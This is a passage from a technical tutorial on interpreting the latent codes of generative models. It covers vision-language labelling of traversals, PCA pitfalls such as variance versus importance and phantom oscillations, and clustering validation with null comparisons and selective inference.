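A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can label far more traversals than people can. In *Explaining latent representations of generative models with large multimodal models*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4-vision rows of 11 images from VAEs trained on digits, dSprites and 3D Shapes. They asked for several answers per row, and if the average similarity between the answers fell below a threshold, the system returned "no clear explanation".

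This separated clear rows from unclear ones almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, there were only 54 rows, six from each of nine models, and the reported scores imply that just five were unclear. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same rows. More importantly, GPT-4-vision can give the same wrong answer consistently. It tended to mistake other changes for changes of colour, and once described a turning wall as a change in the background colour. When a dimension mixed several factors, it typically named only one, so its label would make the dimension look less entangled than it is.

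In the follow-up paper *LatentExplainer*, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as labelling models. For a disentangled model, they showed the labelling model two rows and told it that both contained the same pattern of change. They scored the answers by how much their wording overlapped with that of three human annotators. On dSprites, GPT-4o's score on one such measure, ROUGE-L, rose from 16.2 to 37.3 out of 100, but only to 18.7 without the added hint.

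The hint is risky because it assumes that a dimension has the same effect from every starting code, which is what a traversal is supposed to test. If the effects differ, telling the model to find the common pattern may lead it to ignore the differences. The scores wouldn't reveal this, because the annotators saw the same prompts. Overlap in wording is also a crude measure. In the earlier study, the open model LLaVA-1.5 beat GPT-4-vision on one set of digit traversals by two such measures, even though Zhu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 could only describe the images and not say what was changing.

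These labelling models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but there seem to be no studies from 2025 or 2026 that test newer models on traversals. Recent work labels exemplars instead. *Through the LENS* (2026) has a vision-language model describe what the strongest examples of a component share. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026) does the same with the 20 images that activate a concept most, and in one variant also penalises labels that fit images from neighbouring concepts. The penalty is useful because a label such as "painting" would fit them all. But exemplars from a dataset show only which inputs produce a high value, not what the decoder does when the value changes.

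The reliability of a vision-language model's labels seems to depend on what it is asked to judge. In *DifFRACT* (2026), such a model agreed with human annotators on 81% to 99.7% of generated images in tests of colour and negation, on 72% when counting objects, and on 63% when judging whether a reflection had disappeared. When the model's labels replaced the human ones, one effect shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points and was no longer significant. For size, position and count, measuring the decoded images with a short program is safer than asking for a label. When a property can only be described, the labelling model should see each row separately, without being told that the rows agree, and a person should check a random sample of its answers.

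## Principal component analysis of latent codes

A traversal varies one latent dimension at a time, so it can miss a property that several dimensions encode together. Principal component analysis (PCA) can find directions that combine several dimensions, but it ranks them only by how widely the codes spread along them, and the directions with the widest spread don't always affect the model's output most.

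### The procedure

1. Choose the codes to pool. This means choosing the inputs and, in a model with several layers or processing steps, where to read the codes.
2. Centre the codes by subtracting the average code m from each one. Otherwise the first component may simply point from zero to the average.
3. Decide on scaling. Either leave each dimension in its own units or divide it by its standard deviation.
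4. Decompose the covariance. From N codes zᵢ, compute the matrix C below and find the unit-length directions u for which Cu = λu. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the codes along u, and dividing it by the sum of all eigenvalues gives the explained variance.
5. Compare the eigenvalues with a null comparison. Put the codes in a table with one row per input, shuffle each column separately and repeat step 4.
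6. Relate the components to known variables. The position of a code along a component, called its score, is u·(z − m).
7. Decode along each component of interest, using z = m + t√λ·u for values of t from about −2 to 2.

$$C = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - m)(z_i - m)^{\top}$$

Suppose the horizontal positions of the squares' centres have a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and their sizes vary independently with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. The left and right edges then each have a variance of 104, with a covariance of 96. The first principal component moves both edges together and has an eigenvalue of 200. The second moves them apart and has an eigenvalue of 8. At t = 1, the second component moves each edge outwards by 2 pixels, so the square grows by 4 pixels, or one standard deviation of size.

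PCA has recovered both factors, but position accounts for 96% of the variance and size for 4%. Anyone who keeps just enough components to explain 95% of the variance will discard size.

### Pooling and scaling

Principal components depend on which codes go into the analysis. In *LoopICL*, Balef and Eggensperger (2026) studied a model that predicts labels for the rows of a table by passing their codes through the same network block several times. When they pooled the codes from every pass, the first component mostly tracked the pass number, and information about the class label was concentrated in the next few. If they had used only the codes from the last pass, the pass number would have been constant and no component could have tracked it.

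Scaling matters because the units of a latent code can be arbitrary. In a plain autoencoder, one can multiply the brightness dimension by 10 after the encoder and divide it by 10 before the decoder without changing any reconstruction. If size and brightness each had a variance of 1, this would raise brightness's share of their total variance from 50% to 99%.

Dividing every dimension by its standard deviation removes such differences. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning* does this for the three input parameters of a simulated network of neurons before running PCA. With latent codes, however, this scaling can inflate noise. An inactive dimension whose means have a standard deviation of 0.01 gets the same weight as an active one, so it's important to screen out inactive dimensions first.

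### What the null comparison tests

Even unrelated dimensions produce unequal eigenvalues in a finite sample. With ten unrelated dimensions of equal variance, each component should explain 10% of the variance, but the largest will typically explain about 18% in a sample of 50 codes and about 11% in a sample of 2,000. Shuffling each dimension's values separately across the codes shows how large this effect is for a particular dataset, because it keeps the values in each dimension but breaks the links between dimensions.

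The usual rule is to shuffle many times and keep components whose eigenvalues exceed nearly all the shuffled eigenvalues of the same rank. This is a form of parallel analysis, one way to choose the number of components listed in the course notes of SOCR, a teaching resource at the University of Michigan. The neuron study uses a permutation test with 10,000 repetitions, where the p-value is the share of simulated values above the real explained variance.

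In the edges example, shuffling leaves two unrelated columns with a variance of 104 each, so both shuffled eigenvalues are near 104. The position component, with an eigenvalue of 200, passes. The size component, with an eigenvalue of 8, fails, although it represents a real factor perfectly. The comparison shows that the edges are correlated, but it doesn't show that a component below the threshold is noise. If all the dimensions of a code were independent, no component would pass, even if the decoder needed every dimension.

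### Scoring components against known variables

For a numerical variable such as size, the simplest measure is the absolute correlation between its values and the component's scores. The sign doesn't matter, since u and −u are equally valid directions for the same component. For a variable that sorts inputs into groups, such as shape, one can use eta-squared, the share of the variance in the scores that lies between the groups:

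$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar{x}_c - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here x̄_c is the average score in group c, n_c is the number of codes in it, and x̄ is the overall average. If squares and hearts are equally common, with average scores of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each group, eta-squared is 0.5.

Balef and Eggensperger scored ten components this way, using correlation for the pass number and the model's uncertainty, and eta-squared for the class label and row identity. These scores have different chance levels. With n codes in G groups, eta-squared averages (G − 1)/(n − 1) even if the groups are random. For 500 rows and six passes, that is close to zero for two classes but about 0.17 for row identity, because each row is a group of only six codes.

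They then divided each variable's ten scores by their sum. The normalized scores show which components a variable is concentrated in, but not how strongly any of them tracks it. If one component scores 0.8 and the other nine score 0.08, the first receives 53% of the total. It would also receive 53% if the scores were 0.02 and 0.002, even though no component would then be a useful predictor. A report should therefore include the raw scores, preferably computed on inputs that were not used to find the components.

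Plotting the scores is also necessary, because PCA uses only the covariance of the codes. Dyer and Kording (2023) illustrate this in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* with a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of Gaussians and a line drawing of a dinosaur, which all have the same principal components.

A strong score is evidence that a component predicts a property, but not that it controls the property, so step 7 decodes along the component. The average code m may not resemble any real input, like the zero code in a traversal, so moving several real codes by t√λ·u and re-encoding the decoded results is a more reliable test than starting from m.

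### Why PCA reveals little about a well-regularised VAE

If the aggregate posterior of a VAE matches a standard normal prior, the sampled codes have a variance of 1 in every direction. All eigenvalues are then equal, so PCA can't separate active dimensions from inactive ones.

PCA of the encoder's means is slightly more informative. In each dimension, the variance of the means and the average noise variance σ² add up to 1. If σ² is 0.05 in one active dimension and 0.07 in another, their means have variances of 0.95 and 0.93. In an inactive dimension, the variance of the means is near 0. PCA therefore separates active dimensions from inactive ones, but the screening before a traversal has already done this. It also ranks the active dimensions by how little noise the encoder adds.

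The ranking is unreliable as well as uninformative. When the codes are independent and roughly normal, an estimated eigenvalue has a standard error of about

$$\lambda\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}$$

For λ = 0.95 and N = 2,000, this is 0.03, which is larger than the 0.02 gap between the two eigenvalues. A second sample could easily reverse their order.

The directions are uncertain too. Two components with similar eigenvalues can rotate within the plane they share, and the typical angle of error, in radians, is about

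$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\sqrt{N}}$$

| Number of codes | Standard error of the eigenvalue 0.95 | Typical error of its direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.030 | 60° |
| 20,000 | 0.010 | 19° |
| 200,000 | 0.003 | 6° |

The angle formula is accurate only when the result is small. By the same measure, a direction picked at random in the plane would be off by 52°, so the 60° in the first row means that 2,000 codes don't determine the direction at all.

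PCA can make a good code harder to interpret. Suppose that one latent dimension encodes size and another encodes brightness, a separation that VAE training often encourages. PCA may return two directions at 45 degrees to these dimensions, and moving along either one would change both size and brightness in the decoded output.

Clearly unequal eigenvalues among the active dimensions show that the codes don't follow the prior. If the means of two dimensions each have a variance of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 1.52 and 0.38. The first component's variance of 1.52 would be impossible if the aggregate posterior matched the prior. Locatello and colleagues found such correlations between means in many VAEs, so this is a useful check, but it doesn't show what the dimensions represent.

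### GANSpace

GANs have a similar problem. A generator's random input code z comes from a fixed distribution, often with the same variance in every direction. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by applying PCA further inside the generator, where training has shaped the distribution.

StyleGAN passes z through an eight-layer network to obtain a second code, w, which controls the image. GANSpace drew a million random values of z, computed w for each and ran PCA on the w values. Adding multiples of the resulting components to an image's w edits that image.

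BigGAN, which generates images of a chosen class such as huskies, has no such intermediate code. The team ran PCA on the features in its first linear layer, then transferred each component back to the input by linear regression:

$$u_k = \arg\min_u \sum_j \lVert u\,x_{jk} - z_j \rVert^2$$

Here x_jk is the score of random input z_j on component k. The solution u_k is the straight-line direction in the original code space that follows the component most closely. That layer was chosen because it was the first where variance differed between directions, and because it gave more useful controls than later layers.

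In every model examined, large changes in viewpoint and layout were confined to roughly the first 20 components, while later ones changed appearance and detail. For StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the first 100 of 512 components held 85% of the variance, and images rebuilt from them kept nearly all the overall facial features.

Few of the leading components changed only one attribute. The second component for faces changed both head rotation and apparent gender, but Härkönen and colleagues found that applying it only to the first three generator layers rotated the head with fewer other changes. The eleventh component changed hair colour when they applied it only to two later layers. Many of their best controls therefore combine a PCA component with a range of layers that a person selected. With 512 components and 18 layers, there are more than 87,000 ways to pair a component with an unbroken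 range of layers, so finding some meaningful edits is less surprising than it may appear.

A comparison with random directions gives better evidence that the components themselves are useful. Using a model of cats, the team held the first eight components fixed and randomised the other 504. The pose stayed about the same while the cat and background changed. Randomising only the first eight had the opposite effect. When they used eight random directions instead, fixing them had little effect and randomising them changed almost nothing.

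Part of that contrast arises because eight random directions out of 512 contain on average only 1.6% of the variance, so randomising them should have little effect whatever they represent. But when the team enlarged the changes along individual random directions until they were visible, each direction still mixed pose with appearance. The leading components therefore do seem to separate pose from appearance better than random directions.

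All these judgements are visual. The researchers explored the components with sliders, named the useful edits themselves and described their comparisons with other methods as qualitative. Some edits closely resembled those from methods trained with labels, though the PCA versions tended to change a few more unrelated properties. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) describes the directions as sometimes recognisable but often entangled, so it uses another method.

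The components also reflect the training images. Making a car sportier moved it to an open road, and rotating a dog often opened its mouth. An edit that added wrinkles to adults had almost no effect on a child. As with single dimensions, a component's effect on one starting code can therefore be a misleading guide to its effect on other codes.

The useful range also varied between components. The first ten or so produced realistic images only within about two standard deviations, whereas a later component, for the roundness of the face, produced them up to 20. Standard deviations of the codes are therefore a poor measure of how much an image will change.

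### Variance and importance

Researchers often read the leading components as a summary of what a network has learned. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) gives a clear counterexample in a small network.

The network received 32 binary inputs and had two outputs. One output had to copy a single input, which is easy. The other had to indicate whether the sum of four different inputs was odd, which is hard because changing any one of the four reverses the answer. The remaining inputs were noise. After training, both outputs were correct on every held-out example.

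In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then examined the last layer before the outputs. They fitted a linear regression from each feature's value to the activations and measured the share of variance it explained on held-out inputs. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, divided entirely by the easy feature. Someone who saw only that plot might conclude that the network had never learned the hard feature.

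An intervention confirmed that the network used both features. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference in activations between when a feature was present and when it was absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Moving along the easy feature's direction reversed only the easy output, and moving along the hard feature's direction reversed only the hard output unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one because its two values lay closer together.

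The direction for the hard feature came from labels, which suggests a remedy. Researchers who know a network's outputs or the relevant factors can test every component against each of them, or find directions directly from the labels, instead of inspecting only the leading components.

#### Why the easy feature takes more variance

The easy feature accounted for more of the variance partly because the network learned it first. The network learned it almost at once, and its share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was getting better at the hard feature. To test whether the order of learning explained the gap, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variance.

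The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. In a simpler case, a network computing whether exactly one of X and Y is true can check that at least one is true but not both, or it can check separately for "X without Y" and "Y without X". The two methods reach the same answer through different intermediate activations, so some of the variance comes from these steps and not from the final feature.

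The team gave each of the 16 possible patterns of the four relevant inputs its own label and measured how much variance all the labels explained together. A large gap remained between the easy and hard features. When they also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature had slightly more variance than the easy one. The choice of labels and the training order together therefore explain most of the difference, though the 16 labels can also capture activity that plays no part in the hard output.

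A feature's frequency and its number of possible values also affect how much variance it explains. Features present in 10% of examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn frequent features earlier. Frequency also affects variance directly. If a feature is present in a share p of examples and shifts the activations by a distance d, it adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance. At the same d, a feature present in 10% of examples adds 36% as much as one present in half. In language-like tasks, features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, explained more variance than those with two.

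The bias towards easy features isn't universal. In image classifiers without residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, colour was the easiest feature to learn and explained the most variance. In ResNets, which have these connections, shape explained the most variance although it was the slowest to learn. This reversal disappeared in a task with three objects per image. In the small networks, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, could slightly favour the hard feature with some optimisers. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias simply by assuming that a low-variance component is complex.

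#### A bias or a real difference

Lampinen and colleagues argue that the inferences people draw from PCA are biased, whether or not the representation itself is. They are sympathetic to the view that the representation is not biased, because the two features require different computations and it's reasonable for their activations to differ. These differences also have consequences. For example, a feature with a large variance takes a larger disturbance to reverse.

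The disagreement is partly about what "important" means. Variance is a reasonable guide to how robust a feature is to noise in the activations, but a poor guide to how much it contributes to the outputs, which was equal across features in this experiment. Readers of a PCA plot usually want to know a feature's contribution, so the objection doesn't justify the usual interpretation.

Giving every component equal weight, regardless of variance, would obscure the hard feature with irrelevant activity, because only two directions in the small network can affect its two outputs. Interventions help to confirm that a direction matters, but researchers usually choose which directions to test by PCA or a similar method, so they may never test one that the method missed. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of what the system does and looking for components that account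 for each part of it. This is practical for a network with two outputs but much harder for a system with a wide range of behaviour.

### Waves without an oscillation

A component can also have a large variance and a striking shape without representing anything specific. This happens when the codes form a smooth sequence, such as the codes for successive video frames, one input across many layers, or the steps in a traversal. PCA then tends to produce components whose scores rise and fall like waves, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording discuss this effect in their commentary on Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023).

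A random walk is the simplest example. Start from any code and add an independent random step to every dimension at each time. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives the score of such a walk on component k at time t:

$$x_k(t) = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

where n is the number of steps and λₖ is, in this formula, the sum of squared scores along the component. The first component is half a wave, falling from one end of the sequence to the other. The second is a full wave, the third is one and a half waves, and so on. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

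The waves arise because the similarity between two codes in a smooth sequence depends mainly on how far apart they are in time, and decreases as they get further apart. Waves are the most efficient way to describe data with this property. Slow waves come first because smooth sequences change little from one step to the next.

In a long random walk, component k explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or about 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three, which is enough to make them look important. Plotting the first two against each other gives an arch, because they follow cosines in time, the second at twice the frequency of the first, and cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The walk has no turning point, although the arch could easily be misread as a process that moves away from its starting state, turns and partly returns.

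Small differences in timing have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped pulse z(t), but at slightly different times. If neuron i has strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ, its response is approximately

$$a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t)$$

The second term adds another component shaped like the slope of the pulse, which is positive while the pulse rises and negative while it falls. This component looks like one cycle of an oscillation, although the neurons share only one pulse. Latent dimensions that respond at slightly different times as a square crosses the screen could produce the same pattern.

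The null comparison from step 5 doesn't catch this error. Shuffling each column destroys the smoothness that produces the waves, so the shuffled eigenvalues are much smaller and the wave components easily pass the test. Suitable null data must also be smooth, such as simulated random walks with the same number of steps and dimensions as the real codes.

A leading component that correlates with time doesn't necessarily reflect progress on the task. The first component of a random walk is a half wave, which has an absolute correlation of 0.99 with the step number. When a leading component tracks the pass number in a model like LoopICL, the codes may be moving steadily towards an answer, or they may share a slow drift unrelated to the task.

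Changing the length of the sequence helps to identify a real oscillation. In a random walk of 1,000 steps, the second component completes one cycle in 1,000 steps. PCA on only the first 500 steps gives a second component that completes one cycle in 500, because its period always matches the sequence length. A real oscillation with a period of 100 steps still repeats every 100 steps in the shorter sequence.

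## Clustering latent codes

Clustering suits properties that come in distinct kinds, such as shape (heart, oval or square), better than PCA does. But most clustering methods return groups even when the codes form a single smooth cloud.

### The procedure

1. Choose the codes. Encode held-out inputs, use the encoder's means if the model is a VAE, and leave out inactive dimensions. If you run PCA first to shorten the codes, remember that it may discard the direction that separates the groups.
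2. Choose a distance. Euclidean distance is the usual default. Cosine distance ignores the length of a code and compares only its direction, so it suits models trained to match codes by angle.
3. Choose a clustering method and its settings, including the number of groups K if the method needs it.
4. Run the same procedure on null data that contain no groups.
5. Repeat the clustering on resampled inputs and measure how well the results agree.
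6. Interpret the groups. Compare measured properties between them, and look at randomly chosen members of each group as well as the most typical ones.

Training a VAE makes groups in its codes harder to find. If the aggregate posterior matches a standard normal prior, the sampled codes form one smooth cloud even when the inputs come in distinct kinds. Hearts, ovals and squares then occupy regions with no gaps between them. Failing to find groups in such codes therefore doesn't show that they lack information about shape, which a predictor trained on labelled codes might still recover.

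### What each method assumes

K-means divides the codes into K groups so that the codes lie as close as possible to the mean of their own group. It minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in C_k}\lVert z_i-m_k\rVert^2$$

where C_k is group k and m_k is its mean. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, describe the standard procedure, Lloyd's algorithm. It picks K codes at random as centres, assigns every code to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its codes, and repeats the last two steps until no code changes group. This reaches only a local optimum, so it's best to start from many random choices and keep the result with the lowest sum.

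A Gaussian mixture models the distribution of the codes as a weighted sum of K Gaussians and gives each code a probability of belonging to each one. The groups can have different sizes, widths and orientations, but this flexibility requires many parameters. With ten latent dimensions, each Gaussian has 10 parameters for its mean and 55 for its covariance, so four groups need 263, including three for the weights. Researchers often choose K with the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters. If a single group is curved or skewed, this method may give several Gaussians for it, because one fits its shape poorly.

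Hierarchical clustering starts with each code in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until K groups remain.

HDBSCAN looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones, in four steps:

1. For each code, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, called the core distance. It is small in dense regions.
2. Replace the distance between two codes by the largest of three numbers: the actual distance and the two core distances. This moves isolated codes further from everything else.
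3. Connect all the codes by the shortest possible links, then remove the links from longest to shortest. When a group breaks into two parts that both have at least a chosen minimum size, treat them as new groups. Smaller fragments become noise.
4. Keep the groups that persist over the widest range of densities.

| Method | Main settings | Assumption about groups | Result for one smooth cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
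| K-means | K | Compact, with similar spread | K groups |
| Gaussian mixture | K, or a criterion for choosing it | Each is Gaussian | K groups, or usually one if the criterion chooses and the cloud is Gaussian |
| Hierarchical | K and the measure of similarity between groups | Depends on that measure | K groups |
| HDBSCAN | Minimum group size and k | Dense, with sparse regions between them | Usually all noise |

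The last entry depends on a default in common HDBSCAN software, which doesn't return one group containing everything unless the user allows it. If the cloud of codes never splits, the software labels every code as noise. Small samples with many dimensions can give the same result, because the distances between codes become similar and dense regions are hard to detect.

### Groups in data that have none

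Suppose the codes have one dimension and follow a standard normal distribution. K-means with K = 2 cuts them at zero. The upper half has a mean of √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the lower half has a mean of −0.80. The variance between the halves is therefore 2/π, so the split accounts for 64% of the total variance even though the data have no groups.

A common way to choose K, the number of groups, is to plot the remaining variance against K and look for a bend. For the standard normal, the remaining variance is 100%, 36%, 19% and 12% for one to four groups. The plot bends clearly at two, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of two groups.

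The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are. For one code, let a be its average distance to the other codes in its group, and b its average distance to the codes in the nearest other group. Its score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If a = 1 and b = 4, the score is 0.75. A score near 0 means the code lies between two groups, and a negative score means it's closer on average to another group than to its own. The silhouette of a clustering is the average score over all codes.

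A standard normal distribution has no separate groups, but cutting it at zero gives an average silhouette of about 0.55, which many readers would take as a sign of real groups. The same cut through a ten-dimensional cloud with equal variance in every direction gives about 0.06, because the other nine dimensions add equally to the distances within and between the halves. So no fixed silhouette threshold can distinguish real groups from arbitrary cuts.

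A high silhouette also doesn't mean that the groups vary in different ways. In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that receives several latent vectors from a second network. They hoped that vectors at different positions would serve different functions, so they grouped the vectors by position and measured how well the groups separated. On an arithmetic puzzle the silhouette was 0.45, but the groups varied in nearly the same directions. The directions that held 97% of the variance at one position also captured, on average, 94% of the variance at another.

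### Comparing with data that have no groups

A null comparison shows what score the clustering procedure gives on data without clusters. A simple null dataset is drawn at random from one Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real codes. It should have the same number of codes and be clustered with the same algorithm, K and number of restarts. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how often null datasets have a silhouette score at least as high as that of the real codes.

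The column shuffling used with PCA doesn't work well for clustering. If the codes form two clumps along one dimension, shuffling that dimension's values leaves both clumps in place. Shuffling also removes correlations between dimensions, so a single elongated cloud can score higher than its shuffled version and seem to contain groups.

Codes that beat the Gaussian null don't follow a single Gaussian, but they may still form one curved or skewed cloud rather than separate groups. A second check for a gap between two groups is to project held-out codes from both onto the line through the group centres and plot their distribution. Separate groups produce two peaks with a dip between them, whereas a single normal distribution that k-means has cut in half produces one peak at the cut. The codes must be held out because, with many dimensions and few codes, the clustering can pick a direction in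 which a gap appears by chance.

### Agreement between repeated clusterings

Group numbers are arbitrary, so group 1 in one run may be group 2 in the next. The adjusted Rand index avoids this problem by comparing pairs of codes. Two clusterings treat a pair alike if both put the two codes together or both keep them apart. If R is the share of pairs treated alike, and E[R] is the share expected when group membership is random but group sizes stay the same, the index is

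$$\text{ARI}=\frac{R-\mathbb{E}[R]}{1-\mathbb{E}[R]}$$

The adjusted Rand index equals 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. For example, if two runs each divide 100 codes into two groups of 50, and five codes from each group are in the other group in the second run, the runs match on whether two codes are grouped together for 82% of pairs. The match expected by chance is 50%, so the index is 0.64.

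One can test stability by clustering the codes of several random samples of the inputs, assigning all the codes to the nearest centre from each run, and comparing the assignments. One can also compare clusterings from models trained with different seeds, provided the models encode the same inputs. Comparing clusterings is easier than comparing latent dimensions, because it uses only group membership and doesn't require matching the axes first.

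Low agreement is a good reason to discard the groups, but high agreement doesn't prove that they exist. K-means also cuts a normal distribution, which has no groups, in nearly the same place every time. With two independent samples of 770 codes, the cuts differ by about 0.07 standard deviations on average, so only about 3% of codes fall between them and the adjusted Rand index is about 0.9. Stability therefore needs the same null comparison as the silhouette.

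### Why testing the groups on the same data fails

Researchers often run a significance test after clustering to see whether the groups differ. Suppose someone splits 100 standard normal codes at zero and applies a t-test to the halves. Their means differ by 1.6 and each half has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the t statistic is about 13 and the p-value is tiny. The t-test assumes that someone fixed the groups before seeing the data, but clustering uses the data to form groups that differ.

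Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. They simulated 2,000 datasets, each with 100 points from a single two-dimensional normal distribution, then divided each dataset into three groups and tested a random pair of groups for a difference. The ordinary test produced far too many small p-values. In later simulations by Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, an ordinary test with an intended error rate of 5% found a difference in 85% to 100% of cases where none existed.

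Clustering half the data and testing on the other half doesn't prevent false positives. A cut at zero learned from the first half also splits the new codes by value, so the two groups' means again differ by 1.6. Gao and colleagues still found false positives when they assigned new points to groups with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

#### Selective inference

Selective inference corrects the test by comparing the observed difference only with differences in datasets that would have produced the same groups. Chen and Witten illustrate this on simulated data with two group centres 4.37 apart. They moved the groups along the line between the centres and clustered the data again with k-means, which found the same groups whenever the distance was above 3.59. The selective p-value is the probability, assuming the true means are equal, that the distance is at least 4.37 given that it is above 3.59.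 An ordinary test compares 4.37 with every distance from zero upwards, which makes 4.37 look far more unusual.

They then tried the method on real data that should contain few groups or none. They divided 1,000 immune cells of a single type into five groups. All five differed significantly under the ordinary test, but no pair did under the selective test. They also divided 1,500 images of handwritten zeros into six groups. The ordinary p-values were extremely small for every pair, while the selective ones were mostly moderate. A few selective p-values were small, usually for groups whose zeros looked quite different, so those differences may be real variations in handwriting.

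Chen and Gao tested the codes a text model produced for negative reviews of birth control drugs. They reduced the codes to 20 principal components and clustered the reviews into groups of 41 and 34. The ordinary p-value was 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, but their selective p-value, which corrects for the clustering, was 0.136.

#### Limits of the corrected test

The correction depends on knowing how the data vary within a group. Chen and Gao found that a version assuming equal, uncorrelated noise in every dimension gave too many false positives when the noise was correlated. Estimating the covariance from the whole dataset avoided this but made real differences hard to detect, because the estimate includes the distance between the groups. A large selective p-value can therefore result from a weak test even when the groups differ. In a set of 300 reviews of drugs for depression, birth control and acne, k-means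 found three groups in which 91% to 98% of reviews concerned the same condition. The version with the estimated covariance detected none of the three differences between groups, while Chen and Gao's new test, which doesn't need the covariance, detected all three.

The new test assumes Gaussian data, but latent codes often aren't Gaussian. In simulations with heavier-tailed data, the test still worked after k-means but gave too many false positives after hierarchical clustering.

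Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, extended selective inference to k-means groups in an autoencoder's codes. They test whether the groups differ in a single input feature, such as the activity of one gene. The test's guarantee holds only if the encoder was trained on data independent of the data being tested. Otherwise the tested data also influenced the groups through the encoder's training, which the method doesn't correct for.

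They tried it on tumour samples from 100 low-risk patients, using an eight-dimensional code. With two groups, 22 of 100 genes differed significantly, compared with about five expected by chance at a 5% threshold. With three or four groups, the number fell sharply, although many genes still differed significantly under the ordinary test. This suggests that the finer divisions were mostly arbitrary, though nobody knows which genes truly differ.

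Even a valid rejection doesn't prove that the codes form separate groups. These tests allow every input to have its own true mean. If those means increase gradually across the dataset, cutting it in two produces groups whose true averages differ, even though there is no gap between them. The search for a gap is therefore still needed alongside the test.

### Four groups or none: the 770 children

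Cao, Kyriakides and Vrasidas (2026), in *Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures from the same psychometric data*, analysed teachers' answers to 82 questions about the behaviour of 770 preschool children in Cyprus. An autoencoder compressed the answers to 16 dimensions, and HDBSCAN then put all 770 children in its noise category.

They next applied PCA to the original answers and kept ten components, which explained 64.1% of the variance. K-means on these components gave four groups of 339, 217, 117 and 97 children. They named the groups High Adaptive Functioning, Moderate Adaptive Functioning, Behavioral Vulnerability and High Behavioral Risk.

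These results don't necessarily conflict. If children vary continuously from few difficulties to many, HDBSCAN would typically find no groups and k-means would find four. But the two analyses used different inputs as well as different methods, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered. Running both methods on both sets of codes would separate the two explanations.

HDBSCAN found no separate dense groups at the settings used, but this doesn't prove that none exist. The autoencoder may have lost a distinction between children, or the minimum group size may have been too large. It's also unclear whether the codes went through UMAP, a technique for drawing them in two dimensions, before HDBSCAN clustered them. The methods section mentions UMAP only for display, but the results list it as a stage between the autoencoder and HDBSCAN. If UMAP was part of the analysis, finding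 no groups is more striking, because UMAP often makes gaps look larger.

The k-means result shows that four bands with different average scores can summarise the children. To validate the groups, Cao and colleagues compared them on the three questionnaires and obtained F statistics of 162, 683 and 834, with every p-value below 0.001. F compares the variance between groups with the variance within them. However, k-means had formed the groups from answers to the same questionnaires, so large differences were almost guaranteed.

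Such values prove little, because k-means can produce larger ones from data with no distinct groups. If it cut a single normally distributed score for 770 children into four groups, the groups would account for 88% of the variance and F would be about 1,900. The reported values correspond to 39%, 73% and 77% of the variance. The four groups also fall in the same order on all three questionnaires, as one would expect from cutting a continuous scale. They could still be useful for deciding which children need support, but the study reports no null comparison, resampling or silhouette for them that would justify calling them distinct types.

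In the same study, another model learned to match children with their teachers, and the silhouettes of its codes were about 0.08. Adding a training term for predicting behaviour raised them to between 0.34 and 0.59. Yet a linear predictor of one behavioural score from the new codes had an average R² of −0.009 on held-out children, slightly worse than always guessing the mean. The added term may have stretched the codes along a few directions, which can raise the silhouette without creating groups. Even the highest silhouette, 0.59 for two groups, is close to the 0.55 obtained by cutting a normal distribution in half.

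### Equal distances can mean unequal changes

Every method described so far depends on distances between codes, but the decoder may respond much more strongly to some dimensions than to others. For a small step δ in code space, the output changes by about Jδ, where J is the decoder Jacobian. The squared size of the change is

$$\lVert J\delta\rVert^2=\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta$$

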